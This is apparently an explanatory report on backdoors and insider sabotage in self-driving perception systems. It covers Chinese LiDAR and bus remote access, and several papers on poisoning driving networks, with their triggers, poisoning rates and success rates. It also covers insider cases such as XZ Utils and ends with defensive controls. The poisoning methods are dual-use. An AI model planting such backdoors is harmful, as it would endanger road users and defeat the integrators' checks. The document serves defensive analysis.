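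The recall covered far more vehicles than the leap-year bug stopped, but the failure was less disruptive. Damaged chips usually fail one at a time, so the recall figure is the number of cars that might have the problem, not the number that lost their LiDAR at once. These cars also have a human driver. But new firmware cannot fix a damaged chip, so repairs are likely to be slower than Hesai's were.

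Nothing in the summary suggests that the fault was deliberate. The OECD's database still puts the recall under the same headline as American security concerns about Chinese LiDAR, although a damaged power chip has no apparent bearing on them. It also classes the recall as an "incident" but the leap-year failure, which stopped fleets, as only a "hazard" because it caused no direct harm. Counting entries in such a database would therefore reveal very little about sabotage.

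### The Idaho review

Only one outside examination of Chinese LiDAR has reached the news. Idaho National Laboratory is conducting it with funding from one or more unnamed vehicle companies. According to Gil's summary of TechCrunch's report, the laboratory is looking for weaknesses that would matter if Chinese sensors became common in American vehicles. It will not discuss the work with the press.

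No findings had become public by early December 2026, and perhaps none will, since a private sponsor may keep the results to itself. The sponsor's motive is also unclear. American carmakers are increasingly tempted by sensors that cost a few hundred dollars, so the sponsor might want reassurance before buying them. It might equally be a company that hopes to see the sensors banned, as at least two bills in Congress propose.

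If the laboratory reports a flaw, readers will need to check what kind it is. A poorly protected settings page would be a design weakness of a kind found in products from every country, and showing that someone left it open on purpose would take further evidence. A clean result would apply only to the firmware versions tested, not to later updates. TechCrunch considers a mass shutdown of Chinese LiDARs only a fear for now.

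### Remote access to Norwegian buses

A better-documented test, though not one focused on perception, took place in 2025. Ruter, the public-transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding region, examined two electric buses in an isolated environment: a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The connection used a mobile network and a Romanian SIM card, and it reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, use it to stop a bus or make it inoperable. The test did not show that anyone could steer or drive the bus remotely. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send images out. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates over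 the air.

Yutong replied that it follows the laws of the countries where its vehicles operate, stores the data from its European buses in a data centre in Frankfurt, and uses the data only to maintain and improve the vehicles. Ruter did not report that Yutong had misused the access.

Ruter found a maintenance channel, of a kind that many modern vehicles have, that could be used to disable the bus. It found no concealed code waiting for a trigger, so this was not a backdoor as this report uses the term, though press coverage often described it as a Chinese kill switch. In one respect the channel is more worrying than a backdoor, because a supplier that can send new software at any time doesn't need to hide anything in advance, and an inspector who took the bus apart today would find nothing wrong with it.

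It is also easier to deal with, because Ruter knew where the connection was and could remove the SIM card or hold back an update until someone had checked it. The same goes for a LiDAR, provided that new firmware reaches the sensor only through the integrator. FDD says that many LiDARs receive their updates over the internet. An integrator that allows this without checking the updates gives the supplier much the same access that Yutong had.

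## How can a bought-in neural network carry a backdoor?

A neural network's behaviour comes from training, not from readable code, so an integrator cannot have it checked in the same way as a firmware update. An attacker who controls even a small part of the training can plant a backdoor, and the finished network can still pass ordinary accuracy tests.

Researchers have planted backdoors in a range of driving networks, typically by altering between 0.5% and 15% of the training examples. The networks then missed cars, labelled pedestrians as cars, or reported a left-hand bend where the road went right. In one experiment, a small driverless vehicle turned the wrong way and hit trees. Nearly all of this work used research networks and small public datasets, so it is much better evidence that the technique works in research settings than that it would work on a commercial robotaxi.

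### One set of weights, two behaviours

A network's weights are the numbers that turn its input into its output. Training adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the annotations in its training examples. Training does not require the annotations to be true or to follow a single rule. If the annotations put a box around every car except those with a certain object on the roof, a network with the best-fitting weights will miss cars with that object and detect other cars.

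Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, and Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, both write the attacker's objective as a sum of two losses:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over clean examples + Σ L(f(x′), y′) over triggered examples

Here f is the network, L measures the error in its answer, x is an ordinary scene, and y is the correct annotation for x. The scene x′ contains the trigger, and y′ is the answer the attacker wants, which might be an empty list of objects. The training software minimises the whole sum and handles both kinds of example the same way.

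The same weights can handle both normal inputs and inputs containing the trigger with very little conflict, provided the trigger is rare and easy to recognise. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the earliest papers on such attacks, explains why by imagining two networks side by side. One does the normal job, the other detects only the trigger, and a final layer lets the trigger detector override the normal output. An attacker usually has to deliver a network of a fixed design and cannot add a second one, but a large network has enough spare capacity that training can fit both functions into the same weights.

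An accuracy test measures how well a network performs when the trigger is absent, so a network with a backdoor can pass it. Suppose an integrator runs a bought-in network on 10,000 new scenes and accepts it if it finds at least 95% of the cars. If none of those scenes contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the score. If one does, the score changes by roughly 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. Collecting ten times as many scenes from the same roads wouldn't help, because the test would have to include the trigger, and only the attacker knows what it is.

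### What survived retraining in BadNets

Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on American traffic signs by training a network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The network's accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than 1%.

Developers often download a network trained for one task and retrain it briefly for a related one. This is called transfer learning, and it saves most of the cost of training. Gu and colleagues did as a customer might and retrained their backdoored network for American signs to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained network performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the image.

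The trigger made the American network give one wrong answer that the attacker had chosen, but it only made mistakes more frequent in the Swedish network. A likely explanation for the surviving effect is that transfer learning often replaces or retrains only the last layers of a network, which turn visual features into a final answer. The earlier layers pass to the new network mostly unchanged, including any parts that respond to the trigger.

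The Swedish result means that an integrator whose driving model derives from another company's network, as Alpamayo 1.5 does, can't assume that further training has removed a backdoor. But the result gives little idea of how much of a backdoor would survive in a modern driving model, which is far larger than a 2017 sign classifier and may be retrained much more heavily.

### Poisoned data

The attacker with the least access can only poison the training data, but can do so at several points. Developers use public datasets and sometimes collect recordings from the owners of self-driving cars, who may also supply the annotations. Many developers pay outside companies to annotate their images. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats a malicious annotation company as the main threat.

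An attacker who changes the annotations risks discovery, because a reviewer may notice a car with no box around it. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every annotation correct, including those of the triggered examples in the formula. The attacker might add scenes in which some cars carry an odd-looking object, all correctly labelled "car". The network can generalise from these scenes by treating the object as evidence of a car, and may later label a pedestrian carrying the same object "car".

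*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who puts the object on cars in a public place and waits for a data-collection vehicle to drive past, without ever touching a computer at the developer or its suppliers. Parsons and Li argue that altered annotations are an unrealistic threat because developers either review outside annotations or produce their own under tight control. That is a fair objection to an attack by a stranger who submits data, but it is less convincing if the attacker works for the company the developer pays for annotation, since the developer may also rely on that company for the review.

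### Tampered weights, files and tools

A malicious supplier that trains the whole network can plant a backdoor much more easily than an outsider can. Gu and colleagues assume that such a supplier can add any number of poisoned examples, change the training settings, or even set the weights by hand. Researchers often stress how few examples they had to poison, which matters mainly for attacks by outsiders.

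Someone who breaks into an online model repository could also replace a clean network with a tampered one. Gu and colleagues found that the usual ways of obtaining pretrained networks often made such a swap possible. As with firmware, a digital signature would expose only a change made after signing.

The file that stores a network can also carry ordinary malicious software, even if the network's weights are harmless. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain instructions that a computer executes as it loads the file. Malicious instructions could alter the weights after the integrator has tested them, or tamper with other networks on the same machine. File formats that hold only numbers prevent this attack, although the numbers may still encode a backdoor.

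The network that engineers test often differs slightly from the one that goes into the car. To make it run fast enough, they usually compress it, for example by rounding its weights to fewer digits. A compiler then translates it into instructions for a particular chip. Rounding changes a network's behaviour a little, so an attacker could in principle choose weights that cause harmful behaviour only after rounding. A compromised compiler could also add the harmful behaviour, which a search of the training data and original weights would not find. Integrators should therefore test the compiled network as well as the original, though a test without the trigger would still miss the backdoor.

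A backdoor may also pass from a large network to a small one through distillation, which Nvidia intends developers to use with its Alpamayo models. Han and colleagues cite 2021 work by Yunjie Ge and colleagues on backdoors designed to survive distillation, even though the small network trains on the large one's answers and does not inherit its weights.

All the driving experiments described below used poisoned training data, so they provide no evidence about malicious model files or compromised compilers. Both remain plausible ways to put a backdoor into a driving system.

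### Hiding a car from a LiDAR network

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of backdoors in LiDAR object detection. The attacker in the study supplies some of the annotated scans and knows the design of the developer's network, but has no access to the training process or to anyone else's data. The attacker poisons scans by adding an object to the roofs of some cars and deleting the annotation boxes around those cars.

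The team poisoned 14% of the training set for a research network called PIXOR, or about 520 scans alongside 3,187 clean ones from KITTI. They tested the network in the real world by putting a cargo bag on the roof of a Honda and driving towards it in another car with an Ouster LiDAR. The network missed the Honda in 96% of the 187 recorded scans they ran it on. On scans without the bag, its recall, the share of real cars that it finds, was 6 percentage points lower than a clean network's.

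A visible car with no box looks suspicious, so the team also tried a stealthier version. They left the real cars unchanged and attached the trigger to fake ones, which were clusters of points that produced similar features inside the network but didn't look like cars to a person. When 50 people searched the poisoned scans for vehicles, only 13.5% of the observations correctly recognised a fake. The stealthier version still hid the Honda in 94% of scans.

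The trigger wasn't very selective. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the cargo bag with a cardboard box or a suitcase, the network trained on the bag still missed the car in 76% of scans. They present this as robustness, and it is convenient for an attacker. But it suggests that any car with luggage on its roof could activate the backdoor by accident, and an integrator that tested the network on such cars might well discover it.

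A large bag on the roof is also conspicuous. MOBA instead used a flat, coated plate on the rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. It modelled how the coating would reflect laser light, so that the simulated signs in the training data resembled the real one. With 15% of the training scenes poisoned, it reported success rates of 90–96% across four networks, using about 500 real recordings. With 5% poisoned, the rate was 70% for one LiDAR network and 65% for a network that also used a camera.

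"Success" in those headline rates mostly meant making the box around a car smaller, and a self-driving vehicle should still brake for an undersized car. When Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues tried to make the car disappear instead, they succeeded 95% of the time on a LiDAR-only network but 58% on the network with a camera.

Similar signs printed on ordinary paper also set off the backdoor 46–51% of the time. The special coating clearly matters, as the team argued, but at that rate many innocent signs would probably set off the backdoor too.

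The MOBA paper retested two earlier methods, including the one from 2022, with its own flat sign in place of the original triggers. Neither exceeded a 50% success rate. The result is good evidence that a method can depend heavily on its trigger, but it isn't a fair test of the 2022 attack, which used a much bigger object.

### A patch that only the camera can detect

Combining a camera with LiDAR should make a backdoor harder to plant, and BadFusion tested whether it does. The attacker adds a small patch to the camera images, changes the annotations, and leaves the LiDAR data alone.

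Many fusion networks calculate where each LiDAR point would appear in the camera image and attach the image features from that spot to the point. LiDAR points are sparse compared with pixels, so the network uses little of a small patch in the image, and the parts it uses may differ from scene to scene. This largely protected one of the networks, Focals Conv-F, against three older camera triggers, which succeeded only 5–8% of the time.

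However, this protection was a side effect of the design. Another network, EPNet, makes more continuous use of the camera image, and two of the same three triggers succeeded against it over 90% of the time. BadFusion then introduced a trigger designed to survive the fusion step and reported success rates of 90.5–95.3% on all three networks tested, with 15% of the training data poisoned.

The backdoor lowered mean average precision (mAP) on clean data by 5.1 points for one network and slightly raised it for the other two. mAP is a standard score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. A 5-point drop might make a careful buyer suspicious, but only if the buyer had seen a clean version of the network to compare it with.

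Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues inserted the patch digitally, so a real sticker would also have to work despite dirt, glare and changing viewpoints. Even without those difficulties, a patch that looked more like an ordinary decal succeeded 79.5% of the time.

### What does a 0.5% poisoning rate mean?

In MIRAGE, Parsons and Li poisoned 0.5% of the training data for PointPillars, a research network for LiDAR, and reported that it then mistook 73% of pedestrians and cyclists with the trigger for cars. They used clean-label poisoning, so every annotation was correct.

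The 0.5% is a share of the 3,260 training scenes that contain at least one car. That comes to 16.3 scenes, which the researchers rounded down to 16. They added the trigger to one car in each of those 16 scenes.

The test used 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists with the trigger added, no more than one in each scene. The network labelled 63 of the pedestrians and 83 of the cyclists as cars, or 73% of the total. It missed another 37 pedestrians and 15 cyclists entirely, and correctly detected only two cyclists. The 52 missed detections are probably worse for road safety than the mislabelling, because a vehicle will normally brake for a car in its path, even if it predicts the movements of a mislabelled pedestrian rather badly.

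It is less clear how much of this was due to the 16 poisoned scenes. The trigger adds a dense ball of up to 1,000 points around a person, who may otherwise produce very few at a distance. Parsons and Li trained another network in the same way with a ball of randomly placed points. It labelled 42% of the 200 triggered people as cars and missed the rest. The 31-point difference between 73% and 42% measures the benefit of designing the trigger carefully, not the effect of poisoning, because the researchers had poisoned both networks.

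Parsons and Li also varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 15%. With more poisoning, the network misclassified more people as cars, up to 83%, which suggests that it was learning to associate the trigger with cars. But the total share of people whose detection failed changed much less. The simplest explanation is that the trigger's extra points may hide a person from a LiDAR network whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Showing the trigger to an unpoisoned network would test this, but Parsons and Li report no such test.

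Several other choices may make the 73% success rate higher than it would be in practice. The researchers counted a car even if the network's confidence was as low as 0.1 out of 1. When they poisoned 10% of the scenes for a different network, SECOND, the designed trigger succeeded 47.5% of the time at that threshold, less often than the random ball. At a stricter threshold of 0.5, the designed trigger again did better than the ball, but it succeeded only 25.5% of the time.

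The network's mAP on clean data fell from 63.6 to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute most of the drop to the extra training they gave an already finished network, and point out that the network with the random trigger lost even more. They may be right, but a network with the same extra training and no poisoned data would have been a better comparison.

They did all of this digitally. They suggest materials from which someone could build the trigger, and describe a real test as future work.

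### From a false lane to a collision

Han and colleagues showed that a backdoored network's wrong output can lead a vehicle to make a wrong manoeuvre. They attacked lane detection, which finds the lane markings in a camera image, and used a particular arrangement of traffic cones as the trigger. Cones are common on roads, but the team searched standard driving datasets and didn't find that arrangement.

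The attack poisoned up to 100 (2.8%) of the 3,626 annotated training images in TuSimple, a public dataset. It was tested on four networks that detect lanes in different ways. Error was measured as the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lanes. When the cones were present, the average error was 18–26 degrees, compared with 1–3 degrees for clean networks. As few as 20 poisoned images produced errors of 16–25 degrees. On images without cones, the backdoor made almost no difference.

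A vehicle that drives 10 metres while 20 degrees off course ends up about 3.4 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane.

The team also developed a version with annotations that look correct to a reviewer. Vision software normally shrinks images before training, and an attacker can craft an image that turns into a different picture when shrunk. A reviewer might see a right-hand bend with the right annotation, while the network trains on a left-hand bend with the same annotation. This version produced average errors of 21–35 degrees. Developers could look for such images by inspecting them after shrinking, but Han and colleagues note that most training pipelines shrink and train in one process, so people rarely see the shrunken images.

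The real-world trials used a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. At a right-hand bend with the cones in place, the small vehicle's network detected a left-hand bend, so the vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees.

The crash shows that a poisoned network can cause a physical accident, but a full-sized self-driving car would have more ways to detect the mistake. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of sensor attacks that such cars typically work out their position on a detailed map. If the network mistook a right bend for a left one, its output would conflict with the map.

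Later work suggests that cones are also a less reliable trigger outdoors than in a dataset. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes tests with real cones in four closed-road environments, by day and by night. The attack succeeded on 57 of 100 images, a lower rate than in simulation. When the researchers digitally added rain, blur or obstructions to those images, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%.

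### Backdoors in models that also plan

The networks discussed so far only detect things. An end-to-end model such as Alpamayo also plans the vehicle's path, so a backdoor could affect the path directly.

The trigger can be the way several other vehicles move around the targeted vehicle, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025). An attacker would need drivers to perform the manoeuvre, but there would be no odd object for investigators to find afterwards. Ordinary traffic can look similar, and the researchers found that simple poisoning caused many false activations. They added further training to make the backdoor respond only to the exact movements. They tested the attack on five driving agents trained on recorded data with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes.

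Vision-language models, which take in images and text and can explain a driving decision in words, let an attacker place triggers in both kinds of input. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti in the scene with a change of language in the text. It reports an average success rate of 90% on the DriveVLM-Large model, with 2.5% of the training data poisoned and no false activations. Combining two kinds of trigger could make accidental activation rarer, but the attacker would also need some influence over the model's text input, and influencing that text in a moving car is much harder than painting a wall.

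*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video. Each poisoned example starts with four frames that have a rider inserted, followed by four frames of the original footage, which has no rider. The network learns to predict that this rider will vanish. A planner that relied on the prediction might steer into space that was wrongly predicted to be empty. Because the last four frames are unaltered, a reviewer who looked only at them would find nothing wrong.

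### How close is this to a production car?

The table compares the main studies. Success means something different in almost every row, so the percentages don't rank the attacks.

| Study | What the attacker alters | Trigger | Dataset and network | Success rate | Effect on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Scans and boxes, 14% of training set; knows the network's design | Object on a car's roof (physical) | KITTI; PIXOR | 96%, car missed | Recall down 6 points |
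| BadFusion | Camera images and boxes, 15% | Small patch on a car (digital) | KITTI; three camera-LiDAR networks | 90.5–95.3%, box shrunk | mAP between 5.1 points lower and 1.3 higher |
| MOBA | Scans and boxes, 15% | Coated sign on a rear window (physical) | KITTI; three LiDAR networks and one with a camera | 90–96%, box shrunk | mAP about 90 |
| Parsons and Li | Scans only, 0.5% (16 scenes) | Ball of points on a person (digital) | KITTI; PointPillars | 73%, person labelled as car | mAP down 6.1 points |
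| Han and colleagues | Images and lane annotations, up to 2.8% | Traffic cones (digital and physical) | TuSimple; four lane networks | About 96%, wrong lane direction | Almost none |
| *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* | Training examples, 2.5% | Graffiti and a change of language | DriveVLM-Large | 90% on average | No false activations |

All four LiDAR studies trained their networks on KITTI, which has a few thousand training scenes, whereas Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1.5 on 80,000 hours of video, so it is hard to know how the results would scale. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned scenes, 16 might be enough in a dataset of any size, and an object left on a few parked cars would be a real threat. If it needs a fixed share, 0.5% of ten million scenes is 50,000, far more than someone could poison from the street. The experiments don't show which is true, because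 each team changed the poisoning rate within a dataset of fixed size, and the number and the share rose together.

The networks are also research models, several from before 2020. Parsons and Li got quite different results on PointPillars than on SECOND. In digital tests, the attack by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had a success rate of 92% on PIXOR but only 63% on VoxelNet. An attacker who didn't know which network an integrator used would have trouble predicting how well the attack would work.

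Most of the studies tested only the network's output. A self-driving car tracks objects over time, so it doesn't depend on any single frame. If a LiDAR produces ten scans a second and a backdoor hides a car in 90% of them, the network will still detect that car about once a second. Depending on its settings, the tracking software might keep the car in its list or dismiss the isolated detections as noise. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues treat an attack as intermittent if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, but warn that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. None of the LiDAR studies in the table connected the poisoned network to a tracker, a planner and brakes.

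Some of these limits would matter much less to a malicious supplier than to an outsider. The supplier would know the network's design, could poison as much of the data as it wanted, and could keep retraining until the backdoor was reliable and the accuracy on clean inputs looked right. It could also test for accidental activations before delivery. Someone would still have to put the trigger in front of the car, and the false result would have to get past the car's other sensors and software.

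## What could an insider do?

A single employee of a supplier or an integrator may have enough access to plant a backdoor without the company's knowledge. The UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation lists abuse of privileges by staff as a threat.

Nobody has publicly documented an insider altering a self-driving vehicle's perception system. But insiders have sabotaged other software. In the closest parallel, a volunteer spent more than two years earning trust on a project before planting a backdoor in it.

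### Seven jobs and the traces they leave

Companies divide the work differently, but these seven jobs usually touch a perception component.

| Job | What the person could change | Later check most likely to notice | Remaining trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Boxes and labels on assigned images | Second person's review of a sample | Annotation history for the labeller's account |
| Training engineer | Choice of data, training settings, the weights themselves | Backdoor scan or a repeat of the training run | Job records and saved copies of the weights |
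| Firmware developer | Source code that filters or corrects echoes | Code review | Version history |
| Build and release engineer | Compiler, build scripts or the finished file | Independent rebuild from the same source | Build logs |
| Holder of signing keys | Which files the vehicle accepts | Comparison of signed files with approved builds | Signing log, but none if the holder can copy the key |
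| Calibration technician | A sensor's recorded position and angle | Comparison of camera and LiDAR data | Workshop record and tool login |
| Fleet operator | Software versions, settings, sometimes remote commands | Version reports from the vehicles | Control-room logs and the vehicles' own records |

A data labeller has the least access and often works for an outside company. Even so, Han and colleagues needed only 20 poisoned images, in a small research dataset, to make a network misjudge the direction of a lane. Labellers can't normally add anything to an image, so a malicious one would have to find images that already share some feature and mislabel them. If a second person rechecks a random 5% of the images, there is a 64% chance that they will see at least one of 20 mislabelled ones. The reviewer would probably assume it was an accident and correct it, so the company would also need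 to look for patterns in each labeller's mistakes.

A firmware developer is easier to trace than a build engineer because version-control software records every edit to the source code and the account that made it. A build engineer could add code while the build server turns the source into a binary. A later review of the source would not reveal the added code, and the build engineer may also run the server that stores the build logs.

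A calibration technician can do harm without changing any code. The car's software relies on a file that gives each sensor's position and angle, and an error of one degree in a LiDAR's angle shifts an object 50 metres away by about 90 cm. That could make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane, or the reverse. The error would be present on every trip, so it is sabotage rather than a backdoor, and software that compares the LiDAR with the cameras has a good chance of detecting it. A technician also normally works on one vehicle at a time.

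A fleet operator can reach every vehicle at once. The operator could send them an old release that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature, unless the vehicles reject older versions. The operator may also control the logs that investigators would want after a crash.

### Why signing doesn't stop an insider

Suppose a developer at a LiDAR maker adds a few lines that discard certain echoes. A colleague glances at the change and approves it. The build server compiles the code, the signing system signs the result, and the integrator receives the file through the official channel. The sensor checks the signature before installing the update, and the check passes because the file has not changed since the company signed it.

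If an outsider altered the same file on the update server, the file would fail that check. Firewalls, encrypted downloads and intrusion detection also mainly keep outsiders from sending or changing files, and the developer didn't have to get past any of them. The signature helps the developer, because every sensor of that model will accept the malicious code. To stop this attack, the company needs a control that applies before signing, or someone has to examine what the signed code does.

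### The volunteer who backdoored XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems include. An attacker put a backdoor in it that targeted servers. No vehicle is known to have run the backdoor, but the attacker had the same kind of access as a firmware developer and a release engineer combined.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how the attacker got that access. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and kept contributing useful work. Other accounts, probably fakes, then complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its founder, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin was maintaining XZ as an unpaid hobby. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release. As a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept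 (2024).

In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Tan published a release containing a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on an affected server without logging in. Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in test files that reviewers had little reason to examine. The code that activated it was only in the packaged release, so people who read the public source code could not see the whole attack. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that Tan created and signed the backdoored packages.

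Freund (2024) found the backdoor described in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* after noticing odd errors and logins that used too much computing power. In one test, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund, who is not a security researcher, disclosed it 34 days after the first backdoored release, when the code had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

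A good LiDAR implant might give no such clue. The Duke implant, for example, sent its altered data at the usual time.

### Sabotage at Eaton and ByteDance

Davis Lu, a software developer, sabotaged the internal network of the company in Ohio where he worked. The case did not involve vehicles. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies the company as the power-management firm Eaton. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu began the sabotage after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access.

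Some of Lu's code crashed servers. Another part, a "kill switch", would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It activated in September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

The kill switch was a true backdoor. A more careful insider would be harder to convict than Lu, who named the code with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" and left a search history showing that he had looked up how to hide processes and delete files quickly.

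The ByteDance case is closer to the work of a training engineer, but it involved a language model, not a driving system. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) from a former intern whom it accuses of attacking its training infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2024). The company alleges that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance dismissed the intern that August.

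Rumours spread online that the incident had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars. TechNode (2024) reported that ByteDance called the rumours exaggerated and said its commercial projects were unharmed. All of this is one side's account, and no verdict appears to be public.

Even if ByteDance is right, the intern disrupted training but did not plant a backdoor. Engineers are likely to investigate a training run that keeps failing, but they would have much less reason to investigate one in which someone plants a backdoor, because it can finish on time with good accuracy.

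### Two cases at Tesla

Tesla is the only carmaker among these cases, and neither of its cases involved the software that drives its cars.

In June 2018 Elon Musk told all Tesla staff by email that an employee had committed "extensive and damaging sabotage" and had changed the code of the company's manufacturing software. The employee was Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. According to the undisputed facts in *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (US District Court for the District of Nevada, 2020), Tripp had leaked internal information about waste and production problems to a reporter, and he considered himself a whistleblower. The supposed code changes were custom database queries he had written to generate reports.

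The court rejected Tripp's defamation claim. It found that the gist of the email was true and that "sabotage" was at most hyperbole, but it did not find that Tripp had damaged any system. Tripp later agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 and admitted breaking trade secret law and his confidentiality agreements, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-Tesla worker, Musk end feud with US$400,000 settlement* (2020). The case is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, although people still cite it as an example.

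In 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, travelled repeatedly to Nevada to try to recruit a Tesla employee to install malware at the company's battery plant. The plan was to steal data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, and the attack never took place.

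Fortune's *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) reports a bribe of $1 million, while WNKY's *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* reports $500,000. Either sum is small compared with the cost of recalling a fleet, so a criminal group could probably afford to bribe someone who works on perception software.

Thefts of self-driving secrets are better known than sabotage, but they show only that insiders have access to files. Someone who can copy a file may not have permission to change the version that a company ships. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret and later received a presidential pardon. He was not accused of altering the cars.

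Prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that the trial will begin on 20 January. No court has ruled on the eavesdropping allegation.

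### Limiting what each account can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions that its current task requires. The company lists who needs to read, change, approve and release each component, grants those rights separately, and makes them expire. For example, a labeller can edit only the assigned images, and a firmware developer cannot access the build server.

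Limiting access slows work, because engineers have to ask for new permissions whenever their work changes. Administrators are the weak point, because they need broad powers to grant everyone else's. Reducing someone's access also doesn't guarantee that they can't do damage. Lu's company reduced his in 2018, but he still sabotaged its network afterwards, possibly in part because he resented the change.

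### Requiring a second person

Under two-person approval, the system accepts an engineer's change only after someone else has reviewed it. XZ Utils had no such rule for its co-maintainer. Any edit made after approval should cancel it, and neither person should be able to switch the rule off. The rule also has to cover build scripts, training data and calibration files, or an insider will use those instead.

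Requiring two people to ship a change reduces the risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 people at a company can each ship a change alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to plant a backdoor. The chance that at least one of them is willing is 18%. If planting the backdoor takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is only 1.7%, and they would still have to find each other.

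That calculation assumes the 200 people act independently. A recruiter like Kriuchkov could bribe two people and introduce them to each other. But each additional person the recruiter approaches might report the offer to the company, as the Tesla employee did.

A tired or trusting reviewer is probably a bigger weakness than collusion. Carefully reviewing 100 changes a week, at half an hour each, takes 50 hours of engineers' time. A reviewer can't judge a change to a neural network by reading the new weights, and has to review the data and settings that produced them.

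### Keeping the signing key away from developers

The safest arrangement keeps the signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that produces signatures but never releases the key. The build server sends a file to the module, which signs it only if it comes from an approved build. For the most important keys, the company can require several people to authorise each signature, say three out of five. Two of them then cannot sign a file without a third, and losing one person does not block a release.

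This would have made the attack harder for Tan, who wrote, packaged and signed the XZ releases alone. Giving each person a separate signing key also limits the damage after an attack. In a reply to Freund's announcement, Liguori (2024) advised against trusting even the project's older packages, reasoning that the attacker clearly had the signing key. Collin later explained that Tan had signed only Tan's own packages, so users could tell them apart from Collin's.

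Strict custody of signing keys slows urgent repairs. Hesai says it fixed its leap-year bug within a day, which would be harder if three people in different countries had to approve the new firmware. The key holders also usually see only a file's name and digital fingerprint, so they may sign a malicious file that an insider slipped into an approved build.

### Repeating the build and the training

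In a repeatable build, the same source code always produces exactly the same binary. Two teams compile the source on separate computers and compare the results, and any difference means that something other than the source affected the binary. This is the best safeguard against a malicious build engineer. The XZ package contained a malicious script that was missing from the public source, so carefully comparing the package with that source could have exposed it, although packaging normally adds some harmless files.

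Before two teams can check a build by repeating it independently, engineers have to remove every source of variation, such as timestamps and different compiler versions. Repeating the build also does not protect against malicious source code, because both teams will compile it into the same malicious binary.

Training is harder to repeat. The company has to record the exact data, settings, software and random numbers, and even then two runs without tampering may differ slightly, because the chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training somewhat. If they tolerate small differences instead, an insider might hide a small change among them.

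Repeating a whole training run roughly doubles the computing required. A less demanding method is to save the weights at 100 points during training and have another team repeat five randomly chosen stretches. This adds only about 5% more computing, but an insider who tampered with one stretch would have a 95% chance of escaping detection. If the insider poisoned the data before training began, even a full repeat would reproduce the backdoor.

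### Logs that an insider can't quietly rewrite

A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before it with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control.

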